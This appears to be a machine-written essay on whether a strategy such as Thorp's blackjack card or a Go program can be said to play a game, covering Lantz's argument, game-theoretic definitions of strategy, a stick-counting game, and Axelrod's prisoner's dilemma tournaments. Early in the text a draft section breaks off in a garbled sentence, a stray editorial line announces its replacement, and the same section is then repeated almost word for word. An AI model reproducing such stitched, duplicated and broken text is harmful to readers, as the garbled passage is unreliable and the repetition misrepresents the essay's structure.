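# Whether a strategy can play a game, and how a strategy differs from the agent who follows it

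## The blackjack card and the question it raises

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties, a strategy is a rule that fixes a move for every situation in which a player may have to choose. A player is whoever or whatever has a place in the game, makes its moves and receives its payoffs. When only people played games, and kept their strategies in their heads or in books, they had little reason to think about the difference. Game-playing computer programs made the difference harder to ignore. A chess program consists of instructions, like a book of chess advice, but it also produces moves against an opponent and often wins. Game designers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program is a player or just a very good strategy.

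Blackjack is a convenient test case because a good strategy for it fits on a card. The player tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and decides after each card whether to draw another or stand. In 1956 Roger Baldwin and three colleagues published a calculation of the best choice for every hand. Ford (2009), in *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, gives the main rules for hands without an ace that can count as either 1 or 11: stand on 13 or more if the dealer shows a 2 or 3, on 12 or more against a 4, 5 or 6, and on 17 or more against anything else. In 1958 the mathematician Edward Thorp condensed the main features of the strategy onto a palm-sized card and took it to Las Vegas, where, according to UC Irvine Libraries' exhibition *A Winning Hand*, he played blackjack for the first time. By 1963 Thorp had written a book on beating the game, and Time's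 *Beating the Dealer* reported that the book came with palm-sized, sweat-resistant charts. The four people who had done the original calculation mostly stayed away from the tables, and The Tech (2008), a student newspaper, noted that none of them had become a professional gambler.

### Lantz's argument

In a 2024 essay, *How to Play a Game*, the game designer Frank Lantz asked whether a card of this kind is playing blackjack. He thinks it obviously is not, and that a person who follows the card certainly is. The argument for treating them differently is that players pick, develop, apply and follow strategies. The card is only a strategy, a complete description of which moves to make under which conditions, and it makes no sense to say that a description plays the game.

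Lantz then considers other possible players. The dealer, who must stand on 17, is part of the game's equipment, like the net in tennis. If the dealer forgot to stand on 17, the players could stop the game, point out the error and demand a fresh start. The casino does seem to be playing, because it chooses whether to offer the game, sets the stakes and the number of decks, sees the results and can change its approach. A small child who barely understands the rules is playing too, and Lantz sees the child as close to the model of a player. A dog playing fetch is also playing. Lantz treats someone reluctantly talked into being the fourth at a bridge table as a borderline case.

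On this account, the casino and the child understand the game as a game, and the card does not. The card has different entries for a dealer's 6 and a dealer's 7, so in a very loose sense it distinguishes them, but it cannot distinguish blackjack from gin rummy. A player can notice the game, care about the outcome, and decide to do something different.

Lantz then makes a much more contentious claim. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and its descendants choose moves with superhuman skill, but Lantz holds that they too are only very complex strategies and so do not play Go. As evidence, Lantz notes that amateurs can repeatedly beat one of them, KataGo, with the same trick. KataGo's developers notice the losses, mind them and change the program, and Lantz counts what the developers do as the playing. The claim is about the programs of 2024, and Lantz regards the missing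 abilities as a solvable engineering problem.

The two steps are not equally strong. The argument about the card depends on what kind of thing a strategy is, so if it works, it works for every strategy, good or bad, short or long. But Lantz also remarks, half in jest, that a very large card might be able to tell blackjack from other games. Size could not help if the problem were that the card is a description. So the essay contains two arguments, one about category and one about capacity. The category argument does not apply to AlphaGo, because a running program relates to its strategy roughly as the person at the table relates to the card. The capacity argument may still apply, but that depends on facts about the particular program, and the examples of a child and a dog already imply that the capacity needed is quite low.

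### The terms

Some of the disagreement comes from using distinct terms interchangeably. A game, such as a hand of blackjack, is a situation with players, permitted moves, and outcomes that matter to the players. A move is a single permitted choice, such as drawing on 14. The person betting $10 a hand is a player in the plain sense of holding a seat, making the moves and taking the payoffs. TribLive's *Pennsylvania outdoes Vegas on blackjack rules* put the expected loss at about $4 an hour for someone who bets that much and follows sound basic strategy, and that loss falls on the person, not the card. Lantz and the critics disagree partly about whether being a player takes more than a seat, moves and payoffs.

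A strategy is the whole rule, not any one choice, so "stand on 12 or more against a 4, 5 or 6" is only part of one. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a strategy a policy, which they define as a mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, match the game theorist's "pure strategy" to their own "deterministic policy".

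In *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy for a simplified version of blackjack by playing simulated hands. The deck never runs down, so the choice depends on only three things: the player's total from 12 to 21, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can safely count as 11. That makes 200 situations. The program starts with a poor policy, drawing on everything below 20, and ends with one that could be printed on a card. The final policy matches Thorp's published basic strategy except for one small difference in the hands with such an ace.

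An algorithm is a finite procedure for computing an output from an input, and many algorithms can compute the same strategy. A player with a 12 against a dealer's 5 might look up the answer on the card, which is a lookup table, a stored list with an answer for each possible input. Another player, quicker at arithmetic, might work out the expected results of drawing one card and of standing, then choose the better option. Baldwin and colleagues used that comparison to find the card's entries. If the two players always make the same moves, they are following the same strategy by different algorithms.

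An agent is a system that acts for its own ends or for ends that someone has given it. A gambler who wants to leave the casino richer is an agent. Philosophers argue over the exact conditions, and machine learning uses the word more loosely, which adds to the confusion. Sutton and Barto describe agents as having explicit goals, sensing their surroundings and choosing actions. They call the policy the agent's core because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, defines a policy as a rule that an agent uses, then notes that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent". Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the opposite habit in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*. Turner argues that calling every trained policy an agent assumes something that one ought to investigate.

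### Three questions in one

Lantz treats three separate questions as one: whether a strategy can act, whether a system that carries out a strategy is playing, and whether that system is an agent.

On whether a strategy can act, Lantz seems to me-free eyes plainly right.

The draft above broke off in a garbled sentence. This is the complete section, and it replaces that draft.

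## The blackjack card and the question it raises

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations where the outcome depends on the choices of several parties, a strategy is a rule that fixes a move for every situation in which a player may have to choose. A player is whoever or whatever occupies a seat in the game, makes the moves for that seat and receives its payoffs. When only people played games, and kept their strategies in their heads or in books, they had little reason to think about the difference. Game-playing computer programs made it harder to ignore. A chess program consists of instructions, like a book of chess advice, but it also produces moves against an opponent and often wins. Game designers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program is a player or only a very good strategy.

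Blackjack is a convenient test case because a good strategy for it fits on a card. The player tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and decides after each card whether to draw another or stand. In 1956 Roger Baldwin and three colleagues published a calculation of the best choice for every hand. Ford (2009), in *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, gives its core rules for hands without a flexible ace: stand on 13 or more if the dealer shows a 2 or 3, on 12 or more against a 4, 5 or 6, and on 17 or more against anything else. In 1958 the mathematician Edward Thorp condensed the strategy's main features onto a palm-sized card and took it to Las Vegas, where he played blackjack for the first time, according to UC Irvine Libraries' exhibition *A Winning Hand*. Thorp later wrote a book on beating the game, which came with palm-sized, sweat-resistant charts,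 according to Time's *Beating the Dealer*. The Tech (2008), a student newspaper, reported that none of the four men who made the original calculation had become a professional gambler.

### Lantz's argument

In a 2024 essay, *How to Play a Game*, the game designer Frank Lantz asked whether a card of this kind is playing blackjack. Lantz thinks it obviously is not, and that a person who follows the card certainly is. The argument for treating them differently is that players pick, develop, apply and follow strategies. A strategy is a complete description of which moves to make under which conditions, and it makes no sense to say that a description plays the game. The card is only a strategy, so it does not play.

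Lantz then considers who else might count as a player. The dealer, who must stand on 17, is part of the game's machinery, like the net in tennis. If the dealer forgot to stand, the players could point out the error and demand a fresh start. The casino does seem to be playing, because it chooses to offer the game and can stop offering it, sets the stakes and the number of decks, and can see the results and change its approach. A small child who barely understands the rules is playing too, and Lantz treats the child as close to the model of a player. A dog playing fetch also counts. Lantz leaves the reluctant fourth at a bridge table, whom the others have talked into sitting down, as a borderline case.

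On this account, the casino and the child grasp the game as a game, which the card does not. The card has different entries for a dealer's 6 and a dealer's 7, so in a very loose sense it distinguishes them, but it has no way to distinguish blackjack from gin rummy. A player can notice the game, care how it turns out, and decide to do something different.

Lantz then argues, much more contentiously, that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and its successors do not play Go. They choose moves with superhuman skill, but Lantz holds that they too are only very complex strategies. As evidence, Lantz cites amateurs' ability to beat one such program, KataGo, repeatedly with the same trick. It is KataGo's developers who notice the losses, mind them and change the program, and Lantz counts what they do as the playing. The claim is about the programs of 2024, and Lantz regards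 the missing abilities as a solvable engineering problem.

The two steps are not equally strong. The argument about the card depends on what kind of thing a strategy is, so if it works at all, it works for every strategy, however good or long. Yet Lantz also remarks, half in jest, that a card able to tell blackjack from other games might be possible if it were very large. A larger card would still be a description, so size could not help if that were the problem. The essay therefore contains two arguments, one about category and one about capacity, and they apply differently to AlphaGo. A running program is related to its strategy roughly as the person at the table is related to the card, so the category argument does not apply to it. The capacity argument may still apply, but that depends on facts about the particular program, and the examples of a child and a dog have already set quite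 a low standard for capacity.

### The terms

Some of the disagreement comes from using distinct terms interchangeably. A game is a situation with players, permitted moves, and outcomes that matter to the players, such as a hand of blackjack. A move is a single permitted choice, such as drawing on 14. The person betting $10 a hand is a player in the plain sense of holding a seat, making the moves and taking the payoffs. TribLive's *Pennsylvania outdoes Vegas on blackjack rules* put the expected loss at about $4 an hour for someone who bets that much and follows sound basic strategy. The card does not bear that loss. Lantz and the critics disagree in part about whether being a player takes more than a seat, moves and payoffs.

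A strategy is the whole rule, not a single choice, so "stand on 12 or more against a 4, 5 or 6" is only part of one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, call the same thing a policy, meaning a mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) match the game theorist's "pure strategy" to their own "deterministic policy".

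In *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy for a simplified version of blackjack from simulated hands. The cards come from an endless deck, so the choice depends on only three things: the player's total from 12 to 21, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11 without taking the total over 21. That makes 200 situations. The program starts with a crude policy of drawing on every total below 20. The policy it ends with could be printed on a card, and it matches Thorp's published basic strategy except for one small difference in the hands with a flexible ace.

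An algorithm is a finite procedure for computing an output from an input, and many algorithms can compute the same strategy. A player with a 12 against a dealer's 5 might look up the answer on the card, which is a lookup table, meaning a stored list with an answer for each possible input. Another player might calculate the expected results of drawing one card and of standing, then choose the better option. Baldwin and colleagues used that comparison to find the card's entries. If the two players always make the same moves, they are following the same strategy by different algorithms.

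An agent, finally, is a system that acts for its own ends or for ends someone has given it. A gambler who wants to leave the casino richer is an agent. People dispute the exact conditions, and machine learning adds to the confusion by using the word more loosely. Sutton and Barto describe agents as having explicit goals, sensing their surroundings and choosing actions. They consider the policy the agent's core because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, defines a policy as a rule that an agent uses, then notes that people often say "policy" instead of "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Alex Turner objects to the reverse habit of calling every trained policy an agent, arguing that it assumes an answer to something that ought to be investigated.

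### Three questions in one

Lantz treats three questions as one: whether a strategy can act, whether a system that carries out a strategy is playing, and whether that system is an agent.

Lantz is right that a strategy cannot act, and this is true outside games too. Max H, a commenter on Turner's essay, called it "a type error" to apply the word "agent" to a policy. A policy is a function, and only something that executes the function repeatedly, with real or simulated inputs and outputs, could be an agent. This is no more an argument against machines than against people, since a strategy that Thorp had memorised would not be a player either.

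The dealer shows that a system can be an agent and carry out a strategy without playing. Dealers are people with their own goals, who could walk out mid-shift. They also apply a rule that fixes a move for every situation, which *Monte Carlo Methods* describes as a fixed strategy "without choice". Lantz hesitates to call it a strategy at all, with good reason, since a dealer who stands on 11 has broken the rules, while a customer who does so has only made a bad move. Under the Pennsylvania Code's rules for one game in the blackjack family, the player "may elect" to draw, but the dealer "shall draw" until reaching 17.

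The casino meets Lantz's conditions for playing, since it enters the game, follows the results and can revise what it does. One can call it a player without settling whether a company is an agent over and above the people who work for it. But it may have less freedom than Lantz suggests. GGB News' *Pennsylvania Keeping Liberal Blackjack* describes a state gaming board that sets the rules of the game, so neither the dealer nor the casino chose the rule there that the dealer must stand on a 17 in which an ace counts as 11.

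People have made the same distinction about machines. In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Levinson told UC Santa Cruz's campus news that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lacked "autonomy and adaptability", and the article called it a chess-playing automaton. So one can accept that a machine plays and still deny that it has most of what people want from an agent. Lantz's noticing, caring and deciding seem more like conditions for being an agent, and Lantz would need a separate argument to make them conditions for playing.

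One of Lantz's examples suggests that the role matters as well as the system. The video game StarCraft 2 has a story campaign with an enemy commander, Mengsk, and a separate mode in which the user picks a computer opponent. Even if the same code ran both, many people would say that the computer opponent is playing and that Mengsk is scenery. Lantz leaves the puzzle open. If the role does matter, AlphaGo is more like the person following the blackjack card than like the dealer, because a human could take over its role and a poor move in that role can lose the game without disrupting it.

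### The airplane reply

A friend of Lantz's, also a game designer, was unpersuaded. The friend replied that denying that AlphaGo plays Go is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. The friend also called Deep Blue a brilliant chess player and said that there is only one way to measure the brilliance of chess players.

The comparison had been in print since Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, though it was then about thinking. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used it against commentators who said that the machine merely searched through millions of move sequences "blindly". McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the blindness of the steps doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence. But McDermott also thought that Deep Blue was too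 narrow to count as intelligent, since it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece.

The airplane comparison answers an objection to method, and McDermott kept an objection to scope alongside it. Lantz also objects to scope: he grants that Go programs find superb moves but faults them for what else they cannot do. To answer him, the friend needs the stronger premise that making good moves is all there is to playing, as travelling through the air under control is all there is to flying. Lantz rejects that premise and points to Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who finds classical chess stressful and boring. Carlsen's boredom shows that he has a relation to chess that Deep Blue never had, but not that playing requires such a relation.

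Part of the question is about words. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, points out that English speakers say airplanes fly but not that boats swim, while Russian speakers do say that boats swim. What a verb can apply to depends partly on the language, and English speakers have long said that computers play chess. On usage alone, the friend is right. But Lantz's worry about KataGo was whether a system that keeps losing will do anything about it, and that depends on the system, whatever language we use to describe it.

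### An order for judging a case

It helps to analyze a case in a fixed order. The first step is to name the strategy and, separately, what carries it out, because "AlphaGo" can mean either the rule or the running program. The second is to identify the selector, which is whatever picks, builds or revises the strategy. Baldwin and colleagues built the strategy on Thorp's card, and Thorp chose to use it.

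The definition of "play" should come only after that, and it affects even whether a person counts as playing. The games site Electron Dance, summarising Lantz's earlier writing about the mobile game Network Wars, concluded that someone who has reduced their play to an algorithm is no longer playing but executing the solution to a puzzle. By that standard, someone following the blackjack card might not be playing, although Lantz later said they certainly were.

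Once the meaning is settled, the next step is to let the strategy fail, or change what counts as winning, and see whether the system itself adopts a different strategy or somebody else has to supply one. The last step is to look inside the system. A lookup table and a long search can produce the same moves, so a record of play may not reveal which of them was used. Turner would call a policy's computation agentic if it used internal planning to pursue a goal represented inside the system, and finding that out requires examining how the policy works.

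## Writing down the strategy and seeing what it leaves out

The first step in judging a case is to name the strategy, and game theory has had an exact way of writing one down almost since it began. In *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, Kuhn (2003) traces the subject to a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern expanded the theory into a book in 1944. In the early 1950s Kuhn, also a mathematician, formulated games with successive moves in a way that textbooks still use.

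### The definition

In this tradition a strategy is a function that assigns exactly one move to each of the player's information sets. An information set is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. In blackjack one of the dealer's cards lies face down, so a player with 12 against a visible 5 could be in any of several situations, depending on the hidden card. The strategy has to give the same move for all of them. Roy (2005) points out in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that information sets reflect what the game allows a player to know, not a player's poor memory or lack of attention.

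Let H be the collection of a player's information sets, and let A(h) be the set of moves the rules permit at information set h. A strategy is a function s that gives a move s(h) in A(h) for every h in H. The player's number of strategies is the product of the number of permitted moves at each information set.

A strategy of this kind is a pure strategy, because it leaves nothing to chance. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to whole pure strategies, and the player draws one before the game starts. For example, a player might toss a coin at the casino door to decide which of two blackjack strategy cards to use. A behaviour strategy assigns probabilities to the moves at each information set, and the player draws a move each time they reach one. A blackjack player with this kind of strategy might toss a coin to decide whether to hit whenever they hold 12 against the dealer's 3.

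### A card for the counting game

A much smaller game than blackjack is easier to write out in full. Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The player who moves first can always win with this card: divide the number of sticks left in the pile by four and take the remainder, or take one if the remainder is zero.

With ten sticks the remainder is two, so the first player takes two and leaves eight. If the opponent then takes one, two or three sticks, the first player takes three, two or one respectively, so the two moves together remove four sticks and leave four. The first player replies to the opponent's next move in the same way and takes the last stick.

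| Sticks in the pile | Entry on the card | Can the first player face this pile? | Does a first player who follows the card ever face it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | take 2 | yes | yes |
| 9 | take 1 | no | no |
| 8 | take 1 | yes | no |
| 7 | take 3 | yes | yes |
| 6 | take 2 | yes | yes |
| 5 | take 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | take 1 | yes | no |
| 3 | take 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | take 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | take 1 | yes | yes |

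The first player never faces nine sticks, because each player takes at least one before the first player's second turn. The first player can face a pile of 10 or any pile from 8 down to 1, with three possible moves at seven of these piles (10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3), two at a pile of 2, and one at a pile of 1. The first player therefore has 3⁷ × 2 = 4,374 pure strategies that depend only on the size of the pile.

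The formal definition allows far more strategies. Both players see every move, so a strategy may give different moves for the same pile depending on how the game reached it. The first player therefore has 163 possible decision points, of which 48 offer three moves, 41 offer two and 74 offer only one. This gives 3⁴⁸ × 2⁴¹ pure strategies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁵. Nobody will ever write down more than a tiny fraction of them, but the definition includes them all, because a function doesn't have to be written down or used by anyone to count as a strategy.

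### Where the player appears

A game with successive moves can be defined without mentioning strategies. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, lists four components: the players, the complete sequences of moves that could occur, a function that gives whose turn it is, and the players' preferences. The first three determine which strategies are available. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (1994) states explicitly that a player's strategies do not depend on anyone's preferences. The first player would have the same 4,374 strategies if taking the last stick lost the game, although the card would then be a bad choice.

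Payoffs, by contrast, depend on the players' preferences. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, defines them in two steps. The rules first assign each complete sequence of moves z an outcome g(z), such as the loser giving the winner a dollar. Each player i then has a valuation of outcomes, vᵢ, and the player's payoff is vᵢ(g(z)). Only players have valuations in this description, not strategies. Roy adds that an outcome gets a higher number because the player prefers it, and not the other way round, so writing "1 for a win" on the card would not give the card a preference for winning.

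For games that involve luck, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* adds chance as a mover that is not a player. Wherever chance moves, the game's description gives a probability for each permitted move, just as a behaviour strategy would, but chance has no preferences. One could model the blackjack dealer the same way, as a fixed rule with no preferences, without losing anything that matters to the customers' decisions. Conversely, Battigalli (2026), in *Introduction to Game Theory*, defines games so that some players may have no action to take, although the outcome still affects them. In the formal theory, then, being a player depends more on having a stake in the outcome than on making moves.

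This supports the claim that the card is not a player, but it does not help much with a chess program. Whoever sets up the model chooses the players, and theorists routinely choose firms and armies. They could as easily choose a program and assign it payoffs. The mathematics would work equally well whether the program had preferences of its own or the theorist assumed them for convenience.

### Choosing once and going home

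Game theorists often compress a game with many turns into its normal form, in which each player chooses a whole strategy once, without seeing the others' choices. *Sequential Games* explains this with a story about players who each instruct a trustworthy agent (meaning a representative) or program a machine, which then makes all the moves. Some experimenters similarly ask their subjects for complete strategies.

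In the counting game, the second player can face any pile from nine down to one, and so also has 4,374 strategies that depend only on the pile. The normal form is a table with 4,374 rows for the first player, 4,374 columns for the second, and about 19 million cells, each of which records who wins. In the row for the winning card, the first player wins in every column. Once both players have chosen their strategies, the result is fixed, and representatives could move the sticks for them.

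The player only chooses the row, holds whatever beliefs about the opponent that choice requires, and receives the payoff. The representative does everything that an onlooker would see as playing the game. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that playing consists of making the moves. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks that a machine making the moves must be the player, since the machine in this story is standing in for a player.

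But the normal form also leaves out the players' chance to reconsider during the game. *Sequential Games* illustrates this with a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 2. If it enters and the monopolist accepts the competition, each gets 1. If it enters and the monopolist starts a price war, the firm gets −1 and the monopolist gets 0. Suppose the monopolist's strategy is to fight if the firm enters. If the monopolist has handed that strategy to a machine and left, the firm should stay out. If the monopolist is still there to decide, the firm can reasonably expect it to back down, because after entry the monopolist gets 1 by accepting the competition and 0 by fighting. The strategy is the same in both cases, but only in the second can the monopolist still depart from it.

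Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, describe the difference between the two models in similar terms. The version with successive turns lets a player reconsider the plan at every decision, while the normal form cannot represent a change of mind partway through. *Sequential Games* therefore treats the normal form as a useful fiction and rejects the view of some theorists that it captures everything relevant about a game.

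### Whether a strategy is a plan

The card has entries for piles of eight and four, but a first player who follows it never faces either; only the opponent does. Changing those two entries to any permitted moves gives nine different cards, counting the original, that produce the same games. Of the 4,374 strategies, only these nine guarantee a win, because at every other pile the first player can face, only one move wins.

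A strategy includes instructions even for situations that it prevents, which may seem odd. People who know the trick to this game probably remember it as "leave a multiple of four". That is a good plan for the first player, but it gives no move for piles of eight and four, because no permitted move from either leaves a multiple of four. The card's extra clause, "take one if the remainder is zero", supplies the missing moves and makes the plan a strategy.

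The economist Ariel Rubinstein based an objection on this mismatch. Theorists usually introduce a strategy as a player's plan of action, but Rubinstein argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) that they don't use it that way. He was mainly concerned with equilibrium strategies, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. He argued that such a strategy describes both the player's plan and the considerations that make it a good plan.

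A game from *Sequential Games* shows how an instruction that nobody uses could be one of those considerations. A referee puts a dollar on the table, and player 1 can take it or leave it. If player 1 leaves it, the referee adds another dollar, and player 2 can take or leave the two dollars. Player 1 then gets the same choice with three dollars, and player 2 with four. The game ends when a player takes the money. If player 2 leaves the four dollars, player 1 gets them.

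Suppose player 1 takes the first dollar. Player 1 then never uses their entry for three dollars, but it still affects whether taking the first dollar was sensible. Taking it was sensible if player 2 would otherwise have taken the two dollars, which player 2 would have done if they expected player 1 to take the three. If player 2 instead expected player 1 to leave the three, they would have held out for four, and player 1 could have waited and taken three dollars rather than one.

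*Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, which draws on Rubinstein's article, therefore suggests reading the unused entries as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do after departing from the plan. Osborne and Rubinstein note that this reading makes it hard to speak of choosing a strategy, since players do not choose what others believe about them. In games with more than two players, the theorist also has to assume that all the others hold the same beliefs about this player.

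The unused entries matter less in the counting game. A player who faces eight or four sticks will lose to a good opponent whatever they take, so the opponent doesn't need to predict the move. The entries matter only if the first player makes a mistake. If the first player carelessly takes one stick at the start and the opponent also takes one, the first player faces a pile of eight and needs an instruction. They can take one more, which leaves as many sticks as possible on the table, and hope the opponent makes a mistake.

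Roy defends the ordinary view that strategies can serve as plans, but only for ideal players, who can calculate anything instantly and effortlessly. He starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which people's plans guide what they do, resist reconsideration, and are usually incomplete because people have too little time and foresight to settle every detail. Roy argues that an ideal player has no reason to leave a plan incomplete, and that a few "superfluous instructions" would do such a player no harm. A good plan must also be free of conflicting intentions, and a strategy always is, because it gives only one move for each situation. An ideal player would not need to reconsider, having already taken into account everything that could come to light during the game, and so could choose a strategy and then follow it without further thought.

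The backward planning described in *Sequential Games* is another reason to think that planning can produce the unused entries. A player starts with the last decision and works towards the first. Someone deciding whether to take the first dollar might begin by asking what they would do if three were on offer. The answer is part of their planning even if they then take the dollar and end the game. A player could also plan forwards and stop at "take the dollar", and the textbook treats both as reasonable ways to plan.

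Roy and Rubinstein disagree less than they appear to. Roy shows that a strategy can serve as an ideal player's plan, while Rubinstein complains that theorists also use it for other purposes. Roy's reading is the natural one for a printed card, where the entries for eight and four are spare instructions. Something like Rubinstein's reading is hard to avoid for an equilibrium in the dollar game, though the strategy doesn't choose anything on either reading.

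Roy thinks plans do more for ordinary people, who cannot consider every option. His example is a couple choosing between a football match and a concert. They could also stay at home, visit a parent or go to the grocery store, but they ruled those options out earlier by forming an intention to go out together. A strategy gives moves for a game whose options somebody has already settled, so it leaves out how they were chosen.

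### The function, the copy and the process

People use the word "strategy" for a function, a written copy of it, and the process of applying it. The winning strategy for the counting game is, strictly speaking, a function that pairs ten with two, nine with one, and so on. It has no location and cannot wear out. *Strategy (Part I)*, a philosophy paper, similarly treats a strategy in business, war or sport as a representation of actions that might achieve some end, and allows that there may be strategies nobody will ever recognise or act on. The word "plan" can also refer to a state of mind, which can move a person to act. But the paper describes it as odd to think of a strategy, purely as a representation, as motivating anyone.

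A copy is a physical object, so it can burn or contain a misprint, unlike the function it encodes. The card with the remainder rule is one copy of the winning strategy, the ten-line table is another, and a program file on a disk could be a third. They look nothing alike, but they all encode the same function.

A process is a series of events that starts with the pile and ends with a move. For example, a person counts the sticks, works out the remainder and reaches for the table, or a computer runs the program and displays a number. A process can happen without a written copy of the strategy. *Strategy (Part I)* discusses players who discover partway through a game that their moves amount to a strategy they never planned.

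Only the process makes a move. The copy can be one of the causes of a move, but only if someone reads it. If a misprint changes the entry for ten sticks from two to one, a trusting reader will take one, partly because of the misprint. The function can help to explain a move, but it doesn't cause it. "She took two because ten divided by four leaves two" is a good explanation, although it was her hand that moved the sticks.

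Many bad arguments about game-playing programs switch between these meanings. Lantz's argument that strategies cannot play, when applied to AlphaGo, switches from the function the program computes to the running program. The opposite mistake is to reason that because the program beat a champion and the program is a file, the file plays Go even when no computer is running it.

A good strategy doesn't guarantee good play, though the same slide can make it seem to. Suppose the first player has the winning card but miscounts the ten sticks as nine. The card's entry for nine is to take one, so the player takes one and actually leaves nine. A good opponent then takes one, leaves eight, and goes on to win. The strategy was perfect and the card was an accurate copy of it, but the first player lost by miscounting while following it.

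This is easy to overlook because game theorists usually assume that players carry out their strategies. The representative in the normal form is trustworthy by definition. *Sequential Games* says a strategy can be interpreted as either a player's plan or a description of the player's behaviour, and that the two coincide for a player who would always carry out the plan. According to Bocconi University's *unexpected moves are most interesting*, researchers on the foundations of game theory tacitly assumed that they did coincide, until Pierpaolo Battigalli and Nicodemo De Vito separated them. Under that assumption, an opponent who sees the first player take one stick from ten has to conclude that the player intended a different strategy, whereas without it the opponent can also suspect that the player miscounted.

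## Finding who or what selects the strategy

The second step in judging a case is to find who or what selects the strategy. This is easy for the blackjack card, but harder in branches of theory where people talk as if strategies themselves played. In evolutionary models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, "the strategies themselves are the players" and the individuals who follow them are "mere executors". If that were literally true, Lantz's argument about the card would fail, because it depends on a strategy not being the kind of thing that can play a game. So for each theory described this way, we should ask who selects the strategy and who gains when it does well.

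### Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Repeating the game changes the problem because each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

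Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts, mostly game theorists, to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presents the results as a primer on how to play the game well. Axelrod pitted fourteen entries against one another and against a program that moved at random. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) describes a round robin in which each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to reduce the effect of chance.

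The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it. Tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then repeats whatever the opponent did last. It won again in a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who knew how the first had gone.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first exchange 0 to 5. Both programs then score 1 point on each of the remaining 199 moves, so tit for tat loses 199 to 204. But it scores 600 against its own copy, while the defector scores only 200 against its own. In a tournament of just these two programs, tit for tat would finish with 799 points and the defector with 404. Tit for tat's success therefore depends heavily on which programs other people enter.

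Tit for tat responds to its opponent without deciding anything, because its responses are part of the rule. Rapoport picked the rule, and only he could have withdrawn it. The entrants to the second tournament studied the results of the first and chose their programs accordingly, which none of the programs could do.

It is also hard to find anyone who gained from the points except the strategies' authors and Axelrod. In 2025, Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the contest in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat could still make its moves, although its author, Rapoport, had died in 2007 and could no longer gain or lose by them.

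An anniversary competition in 2004 showed the difference between a program and its author more clearly. The organisers added noise, so that a program might misread its opponent's move. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* reported 223 entries, including 60 from a team at the University of Southampton. The Southampton programs opened with a known series of five to ten moves so that they could recognise one another. When two of them met, one sacrificed its own score so that the other could win repeatedly. The University of Southampton (2004) described the result as a victory for computer agents that "collude, rather than compete". *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains the method in detail.

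The Southampton team wanted one of its entries to come first and did not mind which, so it made sense to select a strategy that sacrificed the scores of the others. The sacrificed programs would seem irrational only if each were treated as a player pursuing its own score. The organisers' table listed 223 players, but the team was the only party that stood to gain from the Southampton entries.

### Players who submit machines and programs

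In 1986, Rubinstein, who doubted that theorists really treat strategies as plans, published a paper titled *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move, and the opponent's last move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, while a machine that always cooperates needs only one.

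Despite the paper's title, the players in the model choose automata and are not automata themselves. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among automata that earn the same average, prefers the one with the fewest states. Suppose both players have chosen tit for tat, so that both average 3 points. One player can switch to an automaton that always cooperates, which also averages 3 against tit for tat but has one state fewer. The other player can then switch to a one-state automaton that always defects and average 5, because the opposing automaton never retaliates. So a pair of tit-for-tat automata is not an equilibrium.

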